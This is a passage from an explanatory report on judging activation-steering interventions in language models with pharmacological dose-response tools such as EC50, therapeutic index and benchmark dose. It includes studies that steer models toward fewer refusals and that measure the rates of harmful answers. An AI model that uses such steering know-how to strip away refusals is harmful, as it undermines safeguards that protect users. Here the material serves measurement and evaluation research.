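The exponent is zero only if the Hill slopes h_A and h_B are equal. Otherwise the ratio changes with F. For example, if both EC50s are 1 but A has a slope of 1 and B a slope of 3:

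| Effect | Dose of A (slope 1) | Dose of B (slope 3) | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.22 | 21 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.1 | 0.23 |

Treatments A and B have the same EC50, but their relative potency depends on how often the behaviour must appear. A produces it in 1% of answers at about a twentieth of the dose of B required, which matters if the behaviour is harmful even when rare. Producing it in 90% of answers takes over four times as much of A as of B.

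### How laboratories test for parallel curves

Parallel curves matter most in bioassays, which measure the strength of a biological product by its effect on cells or animals, or by how it binds to other molecules. The laboratory compares each sample with a reference standard. If the sample is a stronger or weaker preparation of the same substance, its curve must be parallel to the standard's, so a difference in shape suggests that something other than strength has changed.

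Some laboratories use an F test to check whether the data contradict parallelism, but this test, like a lack-of-fit test, passes noisy assays too easily. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, which concerns a component of a whooping cough vaccine, describes replacing the F test with an equivalence test. An assay passed only if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes lay between 0.67 and 1.50 and the interval for the ratio of the upper plateaus lay between 0.50 and 2.00. Noise widens these intervals, so noisy assays tend to fail.

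Setting the limits requires judging how much difference is acceptable. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, a study of an antibody drug in 51 assays from 26 laboratories, based its limits on measured noise. Each laboratory received the same material under two codes, so any difference in curve shape had to come from the assay. The analysts set each limit at the 95th percentile of these differences, which allowed the slopes to differ by a factor of up to 1.38. The curves also had to agree in their upper plateau and in the distance between their plateaus. Once curves pass such a test, analysts can refit them with the same plateaus and slope, so that they differ only by a sideways shift. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* uses this method.

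Two curves can pass the test and still differ. In *Establishment of the first International Standard for human anti-typhoid capsular Vi polysaccharide*, the analysts reported a relative potency only if the ratio of slopes was between 0.80 and 1.25. Slopes of 1 and 1.25 would just pass, but the ratio of equally effective doses would change 2.4-fold between 10% and 90% effect.

When dose–response curves are not parallel, some researchers report more than one number. *Identification of Thyroid Receptor Ant/Agonists in Water Sources Using Mass Balance Analysis* found that most of its curves were not parallel, so it expressed the potency of a water sample as a range.

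A valid relative potency is worth this trouble because it can vary less between laboratories than an EC50 does. In *The establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent*, a study of antibodies against malaria, EC50s varied between laboratories by 47–83%. Potencies relative to a shared reference varied by 5–14% after the analysts removed outlying laboratories, and by 10–56% with them included.

Two steering vectors that point in the same direction are guaranteed to have parallel curves. If one is twice as long as the other, the longer one has exactly the same effect at half the multiplier, so their relative potency is 2 at every response level. Vectors that point in different directions are more like different drugs, so an experimenter has to test whether their curves are parallel.

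### Area under the curve

Cancer researchers who test many drugs on many kinds of cell often summarise each curve by the area under it. Unlike the IC50, which describes one point on the curve, the area uses every dose and can be calculated even for a drug that never reaches 50% inhibition. *Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data* describes the area as averaging potency and maximum efficacy. The main drawback of this averaging is that a reader cannot tell which of the two produced a given value.

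Dividing the area by the width of the dose range gives the average response. For treatments A and B from the first example, with dose on a logarithmic axis, the averages are:

| Doses tested | Average response to A | Average response to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 to 100 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 to 1,000 | 30% | 41% |

The ranking depends on the dose at which the experimenter stops. The area can also completely hide a difference in slope. For example, the two curves with an EC50 of 1 and slopes of 1 and 3 both average exactly 50% over any dose range centred on the EC50 on a logarithmic axis.

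Laboratories also calculate the area in different ways. *Clinical forecasting of acute myeloid leukemia using ex vivo drug-sensitivity profiling* calculated five versions, including three that integrate a fitted Hill curve and one that uses the raw measurements. The area is therefore useful for ranking treatments tested at the same doses and scored the same way, but it is hard to compare across studies and doesn't show which dose to use.

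### The drug and the tissue

Even a correct EC50 or ceiling is not a property of the drug alone. In 1983, James Black and Paul Leff published the operational model, which separates the drug's contribution from the tissue's. It links two steps. The drug occupies some of the tissue's receptors, and the tissue turns the number of occupied receptors into a response that levels off. In its simplest form, for a dose x:

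response = E_m × τx / (K_A + (1 + τ)x)

K_A is the dose at which the drug occupies half of the receptors, and E_m is the largest response the tissue can produce. τ is the total number of receptors divided by the number the drug must occupy to produce half of E_m. *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model* treats K_A as a property of the drug and its receptor, E_m as a property of the tissue, and τ as a property of the drug and tissue together.

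This is a Hill curve with a slope of 1, a top of E_m × τ/(1 + τ) and an EC50 of K_A/(1 + τ). Both depend on τ, so giving the same drug to a tissue with ten times as many receptors changes both:

| τ | Top, as a share of E_m | EC50, as a multiple of K_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

Between the first and second rows, and again between the third and fourth, the tissue changes in the same way and the drug does not change. In the first comparison, the ceiling rises more than fivefold and the EC50 falls by less than half, so the drug appears to have gained efficacy. In the second, the ceiling hardly changes and the EC50 falls ninefold, so the drug appears to have gained potency.

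This means that two drugs can look equally efficacious in a tissue with many receptors and very different in one with few, and that the EC50 does not measure how tightly a drug binds. GraphPad's *What is the EC50?* warns against that misreading. A single curve cannot separate the three parameters. *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model* recommends fixing one of them from other evidence, or fitting several curves from tissues with different numbers of receptors.

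In activation steering, the vector corresponds to the drug, and the model and the kind of prompt correspond to the tissue. The equation does not carry over, because a language model has no known counterpart to the number of receptors. But a developer who measures a steering curve for one model and kind of prompt should expect both its position and its height to change if either is different.

### The same steering in chat and in agents

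Pinto ran the closest machine learning test of this, keeping each model and steering vector fixed and changing the setting. In the chat setting, the model answered a single message. In the agent setting, it received the same task in a format for reasoning and calling tools over several turns. The response was whether the model refused. Pinto steered six models towards more refusals or fewer, and two of them in both directions, which made eight cases. Each case used about 200 prompts, the same ones in both settings.

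Researchers had usually summarised such a comparison as a ratio of effects, the change in refusal rate in the agent setting divided by the change in chat at the same steering strength. The first version of Pinto's paper, from July 2026, treated this ratio as constant for each model, so that steering had a larger effect on some models when they worked as agents and a smaller effect on others. The current version tests whether the ratio is constant using full dose–response curves and finds that it is not.

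| Model and direction | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent EC50 ÷ chat EC50 | Range of the ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.07–1.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fewer | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59–3.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fewer | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87–2.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, more | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84–10.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, more | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91–2.01 |
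| Gemma 3 12B, more | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | not scored |

The table leaves out two cases that failed Pinto's validity check. Pinto added Gemma after deciding how to analyse the ratios, so only five cases have a ratio. In all five, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so whether a model "amplifies" steering depended on the dose.

A sideways shift would produce much of this movement. Suppose the EC50 is 2 in chat and 1 in the agent setting, with a Hill slope of 2 and plateaus at 0 and 1 in both. The ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect is then 3.8 at a dose of 0.25 and 1.05 at a dose of 8, because both curves are close to the same ceiling at high doses. A pure shift can bring the ratio close to 1 but not past it, so the crossings must come from something else, such as a difference in slope or plateau, broken output at high doses, or noise.

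The ratio can be nearly the same in two cases even when the EC50 moves in opposite directions. The EC50 rose by 1.013 in Llama and fell by 12.368 in Qwen 2.5 7B when steering increased refusals. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at dose 9 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.02) and 1.04 for Qwen at dose 53 (1.00 to 1.08). Both doses are well above the EC50s, where the ratio is likely to be close to 1 whatever the shift. Pinto found this example by comparing 80 pairs of readings, nine of which had overlapping intervals. The example doesn't show that opposite shifts often produce similar ratios.

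The same Llama answers supported opposite conclusions depending on whether they were summarised by area or at the highest dose. The ratio of areas was 0.97, with an interval entirely below 1, while the ratio at the highest dose was 1.11, with an interval entirely above 1.

Pinto proposes reporting the change in EC50 instead. To check whether a sideways shift was a good description, Pinto used AIC to compare it with a vertical rescaling that had the same number of parameters. The shift fitted better in all five cases. When Pinto dropped doses above the validity limit, the shift still fitted clearly better in three cases, the two tied in one, and rescaling fitted better in the other, but not clearly.

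Activation size does not explain the shifts. In the five cases where Pinto measured it, activations were 9–14% smaller in the agent setting, so the same steering vector was a slightly larger dose relative to them. That would lower the EC50 by about the same percentage, but the EC50 fell by 37% and 64% in Qwen 2.5 7B and rose in Llama.

### How far to trust the result

The algebra shows that a ratio at one dose cannot separate potency from efficacy, and Pinto's data show that the problem arises in practice. The measured shifts are less certain, because Pinto is a single independent author and an automated AI system wrote the analysis plans, ran the experiments and scored the results under Pinto's direction. Pinto published the plans, including predictions that failed, but a replication by someone else would be stronger evidence than further checks by the same system.

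Only Llama had a clearly positive shift, so the claim that shifts go in both directions depends on one model. Pinto's plans include a stricter rule that drops the highest doses. Under that rule, Llama's shift becomes 1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. Without Llama, the ratio still crosses 1 in all four remaining cases, but no pair with opposite shifts remains. Pinto also calculated that the rules for admitting cases made positive shifts harder to observe than negative ones, so the rarity of positive shifts here is weak evidence that they are rare in general.

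The change in EC50 has some of the same faults as the ratio it replaces. In three of the five cases, the shift at 25% of the response differed significantly from the shift at 75%, so the curves were not parallel and no single shift describes them. The estimated shift also varied up to threefold depending on the formula fitted, and AIC preferred the 4PL in only one of the five cases. The direction of the shift was much more stable, with at least 93% of 56 alternative analyses agreeing on it in each of the five cases, which do not include Gemma. Pinto therefore claims only the direction, which is sensible, but a developer would need much more than that to convert a chat dose into an agent dose.

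Pinto dropped the OLMo 2 7B case because its output collapsed. This exclusion did not favour Pinto's claim, because the case would have had the largest positive shift and keeping it would have made the two-way pattern look stronger.

The chat and agent prompts differed in more than format. Only the chat prompts included an instruction encouraging the model to comply, and the agent prompts were three to five times as long. Filtering out incoherent answers left few usable prompts at some doses, in one case only eight that could be compared across settings. All six models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the models that companies now deploy as agents.

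Two attempts to make the results more general fell short. Dividing each chat EC50 by the size of the model's activations cut the spread between cases from 479-fold to 21.7-fold, but Pinto's target was less than 10-fold. The first five cases had met the target with a spread of 2.7-fold, but adding Gemma pushed the spread above it. Pinto also built a predictor of the shift from measurements taken before the model writes anything. It ranked the first models perfectly, but it predicted that Gemma would have the largest positive shift of all relative to activation size, and Gemma's shift was clearly negative. For now, a developer who wants to know how steering behaves in an agent has to measure the curve in that agent.

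### Steerability slopes

Steering researchers have also used the slope of a straight line to summarise a curve. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two language models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. The response they measured was the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers, which equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. They fitted a line to the average response and called its slope the steerability. To measure how well a vector transfers to a new kind of prompt, they divided its slope on those prompts by the slope of a vector built for them.

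Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so it is more reasonable to fit a straight line to them than to a percentage. Tan and colleagues chose log-odds partly for this reason. They also found similar trends when they repeated the analysis with other ranges of multiplier, so their conclusions probably do not depend on the range.

However, the slope omits the starting point. Suppose the log-odds of the steered answer are −1 + 2α in one setting and −3 + 2α in another, where α is the multiplier. The slopes are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the steering seems to transfer perfectly. But the model gives the steered answer half the time at a multiplier of 0.5 in the first setting and 1.5 in the second. At a multiplier of 1, it gives that answer 73% of the time in the first and 27% in the second. Reporting the intercept with the slope would fix this with no extra work.

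An average slope also hides differences between prompts. Tan and colleagues found that on several sets of questions, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the prompts. Braun ranks behaviours by the same slope but separately reports the share of prompts with the opposite effect, which is good practice for any average curve.

A slope is enough to rank vectors if the response is nearly straight over the range in use and the vectors have similar lengths. A ratio of effects is enough if a developer fixed the operating point in advance and makes no claim about other doses. That ratio also holds at every dose if one curve is a vertical rescaling of the other, just as a ratio of doses holds at every level of effect if the curves are parallel. If none of these conditions holds, an evaluator can report the ratio of doses at two or three levels of effect that matter to users,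 with a paired-bootstrap interval for each. Comparing the side effects at those doses then shows which treatment has smaller side effects for the same benefit.

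## What does a tradeoff curve leave out?

A tradeoff curve plots a treatment's wanted effect against its unwanted effect. It combines two dose–response curves, E(d) for the wanted effect and C(d) for the unwanted one, but leaves out the dose d.

The table pairs the invented steering curve (bottom 0.05, top 0.85, EC50 2, Hill slope 1.5) with a loss of accuracy on a maths test. The loss follows a Hill curve from 0 to 60 percentage points, with a midpoint of 16 and a slope of 3.

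| Dose | Answers that show the behaviour | Maths accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 76% | 6.7 |
| 16 | 82% | 30 |

The last two columns are the tradeoff curve. Removing the first column, the dose, lets treatments whose doses have nothing in common share a plot. Doubling the length of a steering vector halves every dose but leaves the tradeoff curve unchanged, so there is no need to choose a unit. A written instruction, which has no dose, can appear on the same plot as a single point.

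Very different treatments can have the same tradeoff curve. A second steering method would have the same tradeoff curve as the first if its effect and side-effect curves were both three times as steep and their midpoints differed by a factor of two instead of eight. If a developer chose the point with a 76% effect and a 6.7-point side effect, but the actual dose was 10% too high, the side effect would rise to 8.6 points with the first method and 13.7 points with the second.

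A tradeoff curve also leaves out the spacing of the doses. A line between two points suggests that settings in between exist, although the model may jump from one point to the other. Some curves also turn back on themselves, so a reader needs to know in which direction the dose increases. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) plotted how well steered answers expressed a concept against how well they followed the user's instruction. Stronger steering always hurt instruction-following, but in earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell.

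Most of this can be fixed by printing the dose beside each point, and all of it by publishing the two original curves. *Genesis Steering* (2026) comes close to publishing both curves. For every even-numbered dose, it reports the rate of the steered behaviour with its standard error, next to the shares of degenerate and off-topic responses.

### The therapeutic index

Pharmacologists summarise the gap between benefit and harm with the therapeutic index, the median toxic dose (TD50) divided by the median effective dose (ED50). The index has no unit, so it can be compared across drugs. Its known fault is that it uses only the midpoints of the benefit and harm curves, while patients and doctors care about the ends.

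A drug can have a comfortable-sounding therapeutic index of 10 and still harm many of the people who take enough for it to work reliably. If the ED50 is 1, the TD50 is 10 and both curves have a Hill slope of 2, the drug works in 99% of cases at a dose of √99, or 9.9, which harms about half of those who take it. Harm already reaches 1% at about a tenth of that dose (10/√99, or 1.0). A compromise dose of 3.2 works in 91% of cases and harms 9%.

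The margin of safety compares the ends directly, by dividing the dose that harms 1% (TD1) by the dose that works in 99% (ED99). When both curves have the same slope h,

TD1/ED99 = therapeutic index × 99^(−2/h).

All four rows of this table have a therapeutic index of 10:

| Hill slope of both curves | ED99 | TD1 | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
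| 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The margin of safety is harder to estimate than the therapeutic index because few experiments include enough cases to observe a 1% rate. Without enough cases, the estimate depends on the formula the researcher fits to the data.

Both ratios require a quantal (all-or-nothing) harm, whereas the harms of steering are often graded. On the invented steering curves, the ratio of the two midpoints is 16/2, or 8. But at the midpoint of the harm curve, the model has lost 30 points of maths accuracy, far more than most developers would accept. For a graded harm, it makes more sense to state the largest acceptable loss and find the dose that causes it.

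### The highest tolerated dose

In the traditional first trial of a cancer drug, doctors raise the dose from one small group of patients to the next until too many have serious side effects, then use the highest tolerated dose in later trials. That made sense for chemotherapy, because higher doses generally killed more of the tumour. But many newer drugs act on one molecular target, and their effect levels off once they have blocked it, while side effects keep increasing with the dose.

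In guidance finalised in 2024, the FDA therefore recommends that companies compare several doses of a cancer drug, preferably in a randomised trial, instead of assuming that the highest tolerated dose is best. The invented steering curves show the same problem. Going from dose 8 to dose 16 increases the intended effect by 6 points and the side effects by 23. Choosing the highest dose at which the model still wrote fluent English might well mean choosing 16.

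### Comparing costs at the same effect

Testing each treatment at one setting often doesn't show which is better. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer, a commercial steering tool, with prompting the model for the desired style. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on exam questions was 46% with Auto Steer and 66% with prompting. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it was 73% and 87%, respectively.

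But Auto Steer also changed the behaviour more. On the larger model, the behaviour score was 3.09 with no intervention, 3.11 with prompting and 3.57 with Auto Steer. Prompting had almost no effect there, so it is not surprising that it caused no losses. Auto Steer's losses were measured at only one setting, and without a sweep of doses we can't tell whether weaker steering would have matched the effect of prompting with much smaller losses.

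A matched-effect comparison avoids this by finding the dose at which each treatment produces the same effect and comparing the side effects at those doses. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used this method to test whether steering does more damage to a compressed model. Developers often compress a model to save memory by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. For each version of a model, Bhandari and Wade built a steering vector for positive or negative sentiment and swept its strength. They measured damage as the drop in accuracy on 200 maths word problems compared with the same version unsteered. They set the target effect at half of the strongest effect in the 16-bit version, or at 40% or 30% if reaching half already lowered that version's accuracy by 10 points. They then used each version's own curve to find the dose that reached the target, and measured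 the damage at that dose.

The table shows how much more accuracy the compressed version lost than the 16-bit version, as a fraction, with 90% intervals. Negative numbers mean the compressed version lost less.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
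| Pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to call two costs equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 0.03 of zero. The pooled 8-bit result meets this criterion, and the 4-bit result is inconclusive. They present both results as descriptive because the data cover only the first three of twelve planned combinations of model and behaviour.

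The pooled 4-bit figure is a poor summary because its negative sign comes entirely from Mistral. Compressing Mistral to 4 bits cut its accuracy from about 54% to about 35% before any steering. Bhandari and Wade suggest that it had less accuracy left to lose, but that can only be part of the explanation. Steering lowered the 16-bit models' accuracy by 2 to 5 points, so a difference of −8 points implies that steering slightly improved the 4-bit Mistral. A low starting accuracy can limit a loss but can't produce a gain, so chance probably contributed. For a developer, the 19 points lost to compression matter far more than either figure. A matched-effect comparison should therefore report each version's unsteered accuracy as well as the change from steering.

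One can also match vectors on their side effects and compare their intended effects. Raj adjusted random vectors until they disturbed a model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering vector did. The random vectors moved the intended behaviour by 1.4 percentage points or less on average in each of four models, while the real vectors moved it by 8 to 17 points. The intended effect is therefore not just a by-product of disturbing the model.

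### When the matching goes wrong

Bhandari and Wade also steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning, but their matching rule failed in this test. The rule defined the strongest effect as the measurement furthest from the unsteered value. At high strengths every answer failed, either by running on to the length limit or by stopping at once, and the analysis recorded a typical length of zero. In three of the four models, that zero counted as the strongest effect, so the rule's target was the dose that brought the length halfway down to zero, even when the aim was longer answers.

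In all 60 combinations of model, compression and resample, the dose for half the effect fell at the edge of the collapse. As a result, the estimated loss of accuracy averaged 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed at the neighbouring doses, and 53 points where 30% or more failed.

Bhandari and Wade repaired the rule by first dropping every dose at which more than 10% of answers failed, then looking for the strongest effect. The matched loss in maths accuracy then fell to between 0.6 and 2.3 points in the 16-bit models, though Llama remained unstable. These figures are rough because some are interpolated from accuracy measured around the old doses. No matched dose existed for shorter answers. The models shortened their reasoning by at most 12–30% and then abruptly produced nothing. A tradeoff curve drawn across that jump would show settings that no developer can use.

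The measure of lost capability can fail as well. Bhandari and Wade first planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but found that accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. They were adding the vector only at the last position in the text, and the model answers a multiple-choice question in a single step, so the intervention acted only once. In a written solution, it acts again at every new word. When they steered every position, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. Without a positive control like this second run, a flat curve may mean only that the intervention was barely applied during the test.

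### How steering studies choose a usable window

Researchers often use the word "window" for the range of doses that are strong enough to work without doing too much damage. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) borrows the term "therapeutic window" and finds a clear one for only two of five traits. For two others, stronger steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it. For the fifth, moderate steering made performance worse and strong steering produced a different, stable behaviour.

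Where the window ends depends on what the researcher counts as damage, and many studies count only broken text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered models towards positive or negative emotional states. Their full dose was the strongest at which, in both directions, at least 75% of passages passed automatic checks for length, repetition and variety of words, and the text shifted measurably in the intended direction. These doses ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 of the size of a typical activation. This rule gives something close to a maximum tolerated dose, and it allows up to a quarter of passages to be broken. That matters less in their study than it would in a product, because they also report results at lower doses.

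Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, show how much a coherence check can miss. For each of about 50 behaviours, they found the widest range of steering strengths that produced no degenerate text, generated answers at five strengths within it, and had a judge model score every answer on 67 behaviours. Even within this range, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. However, they measured each change across the whole range, and some ranges are wider than others. A behaviour may have many side effects simply because they could steer it further. Comparing side effects at strengths that change each steered behaviour by the same amount would reveal this.

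Automatic measures of broken text can miss some failures. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, sorted nine models by how much perplexity changed between the weakest and strongest steering. Perplexity rose 12-fold to 125-fold in the Llama and Qwen models, whose text became incoherent. But in two Gemma 3 models it dropped to 0.6 and 0.3 of its value under the weakest steering, because the models repeated the same words, which is easy to predict. A Gemma 2 model that Jeong judged coherent had a ratio of 0.2, so no cut-off on perplexity alone separates the good outputs from the bad.

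The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* instead tests ability while steering Gemma 3 models towards the false answer that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. It defines the window as the gap between the share of answers containing "owl" and the share of coding questions the model got wrong. The gap was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the false answer. The coding test had only five questions, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of 43%. The post is a reasonable basis for a larger experiment, but its estimates of where the window begins and ends are too uncertain to mean much.

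### Does a selectivity index help?

Some interpretability researchers propose a fuller report with three doses: the threshold, where the wanted effect first becomes reliable; the plateau, where it levels off; and the off-target onset, where unrelated abilities start to get worse. They add a selectivity index, the size of the wanted effect divided by the size of the unwanted one at the threshold dose.

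Plotting both curves to find these doses is good practice, but the threshold and the onset depend on how many prompts the evaluator uses, just as the minimal toxic dose depended on the number of animals. On the invented curve, if the evaluator doubles the dose each time, a test with 100 separate prompts per dose would typically first detect the behaviour at dose 0.5. Using 1,000 prompts per dose would usually lower that to 0.25, whereas adding prompts doesn't shift an EC50 in this way.

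The selectivity index has a more serious problem. In drug discovery it is usually a ratio of doses, such as the dose that poisons cells divided by the dose that works. The version for models is a ratio of effects, and it changes with the dose:

| Dose | Wanted effect (points gained) | Cost (points lost) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.015 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.12 | about 340 |
| 8 | 71 | 6.7 | 11 |
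| 16 | 77 | 30 | 2.6 |

The proposal adopts its cut-offs from drug discovery as conventions: an index below 10 is not selective, above 100 is acceptable and above 1,000 is excellent. By those standards, the same steering vector is excellent at dose 1 and not selective at dose 16. Fixing the dose at the threshold doesn't help much, because the side effect there is often too small to distinguish from zero, and dividing by it gives an almost arbitrary number. The index also depends on units. If the side effect is a rise in perplexity, recording the main effect as 0.21 instead of 21 points lowers the index a hundredfold.

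The cut-offs therefore have no basis in models. Drug developers want wide margins partly because the same pill produces different concentrations in different people. Someone who steers a model sets the dose directly, so a much narrower margin may be enough. If evaluators calculated a ratio of doses, as drug developers do, a cut-off of 100 might exclude most steering vectors. In four of Jeong's nine models, the text was already incoherent at ten times the weakest strength tested.

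### Uncertainty in both directions

Each point on a tradeoff curve has sampling error in both its effect and its cost. Vertical and horizontal error bars are adequate if the two are measured on unrelated prompts, such as requests for one and maths questions for the other. If both are measured from the same answers, their errors are correlated and the evaluator should draw a tilted ellipse instead. The bootstrap is simpler in either case. The evaluator plots one tradeoff curve per resample, all on the same axes. When effect and cost come from the same prompts, each prompt's two measurements should stay paired in the resampling.

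Uncertainty in the effect also makes a matched cost less certain, because it shifts the dose at which the evaluator reads the cost. If the two errors are independent, then approximately

variance of matched cost = variance of C + (slope of tradeoff curve)² × variance of E.

The slope here is the extra cost per extra point of effect. On the invented curves, it is about 0.01 at dose 2 and 1.5 at dose 8. With 200 unrelated prompts, the effect at dose 8 has a standard error of 3 points. Multiplied by the slope, that error alone contributes 4.5 points to the standard error of the matched cost. At dose 2, the contribution is negligible. Comparing treatments near the steep end of the curve therefore requires many prompts to measure the effect as well as the cost.

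### When one curve dominates another

One treatment dominates another over a range of effects if it reaches every effect in that range with no greater downside, and at least one of them with a smaller downside. If the curves cross within the range, neither treatment dominates, and the choice depends on how much effect the developer needs. A claim of dominance requires simultaneous bands because it covers the whole range.

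Wu, Arora and colleagues claim that ReFT-r1, a steering method they introduced, had the highest concept score at any given instruction score in their tests on two Gemma 2 models. Their plot shows averages without error bands. It also leaves out fluency, which they measured, so the claim covers only one of the two qualities that steering can reduce. They were more careful when choosing a single steering strength, picking the best one on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half.

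Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two models, with side effects that included language quality, exam performance, bias and resistance to misuse. Every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had greater combined side effects. No steering method therefore dominated prompting, but this doesn't show that prompting dominated steering, since a method with a stronger effect and greater side effects is neither better nor worse until someone decides how much each matters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that steering remains useful for reaching strong effects.

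The result also depends on how the side effects were combined into one number. A treatment that dominates on an average of several side effects may be worse on the one that matters most to a particular user. Dominance on each side effect separately is a stronger claim and requires no weights.

### A test case

Raj's study is a good test of these standards because it includes safety behaviours such as refusal and chooses strengths by limiting the loss of accuracy on other tasks. For each behaviour and direction in four models, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The lower end of a 95% interval for the change in accuracy had to stay within the limit on every test. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions.

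On most of the points above, the study does well. It publishes the effect and the cost at every strength, so the dose is not lost, and the retest guards against settings that looked good by chance. That guard was necessary:

| Budget (points) | Nonzero settings chosen | Kept both effect and budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (77%) |

Choosing the strongest dose that passes favours doses that passed by luck, so we should expect some failures. The 1-point budget was also too tight for the number of questions. Suppose steering does no net harm but changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, equally often in each direction. The lower end of the interval then averages 1 point below zero, so a harmless setting fails about half the time. Raj recognises that this may partly explain the low survival rate.

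The weaknesses are in what the two axes measure. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on written maths problems, which the budget did not cover, fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 maths problems, and only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear fall, but the average fall was much larger than the budget. This may be because, as Bhandari and Wade found, steering has fewer chances to affect a multiple-choice answer than a long solution.

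The wanted effect had a similar problem. Raj measured refusal by the probability the model gave to one of two prepared answers. When the models wrote their own answers, a judge model scored refusal from 0 to 4 on 24 prompts per model. Steering against refusal lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25, as intended, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. The second change is small and may be noise, but it is no evidence that steering towards refusal makes the models refuse more. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could therefore pick a point on Raj's tradeoff curve that shows a solid gain in refusal and a small side effect, then find in use that the model refuses no more than before and the side effect is larger.

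## How can a limit on harm be read from a curve?

Regulators of food additives, pesticides and contaminants need a single dose to work from at which any harm is small. For decades toxicologists picked it from the doses they had tested, but many now estimate it from a fitted curve. An AI developer that reports "no failures observed" in a safety test is using something close to the older method.

### The highest dose with no detected harm

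The older method gives the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), defines it as the highest tested dose at which a study found no evidence of harm. Toxicologists usually find it by comparing each dosed group with an untreated control in a significance test.

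The NOAEL has to be one of the tested doses. If a study used doses of 4 and 8 and found harm only at 8, the NOAEL is 4, whether harm becomes noticeable at 4.1 or at 7.9. If a study found no harm at any dose, the NOAEL is the highest dose tested, however low that was.

A more serious fault is that weak studies tend to give higher NOAELs. Suppose that an unsteered model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts. Steering makes a share of the other answers harmful, and that share follows a Hill curve from 0 to 1 with an ED50 of 16 and a slope of 2. An evaluator compares doses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with the unsteered model. With 20 separate prompts per dose, the most likely NOAEL is 8, even though that dose makes a fifth of the otherwise harmless answers harmful. With 3,000 prompts per dose, the most likely NOAEL is 1. An evaluator who wants a high limit therefore has a reason to run a small test.

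Real studies have the same problem. More and colleagues calculate that for quantal harms the undetected effect at the NOAEL can exceed 10%, and that the estimated effect at that dose averages close to 10% across many studies.

Setting a limit also involves expert judgement. Some assessors dismiss a small but statistically significant change as harmless, while others count a small non-significant one as harm. In *use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, the guidance that EFSA replaced in 2022, Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) mention that such judgements led two expert bodies to different decisions about ractopamine, a veterinary drug.

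### The benchmark dose

The benchmark dose (BMD) method starts with an amount of harm and works back to the dose that causes it. The assessor first chooses a small increase in harm, called the benchmark response. For a quantal harm, EFSA prefers to state it as extra risk:

extra risk = (rate at the dose − rate at dose zero) / (1 − rate at dose zero)

Extra risk is the share of otherwise unharmed cases that the dose harms. EFSA's default is 10%. In the invented example, 10% extra risk means the rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 2 + 0.1 × 98, or 11.8%.

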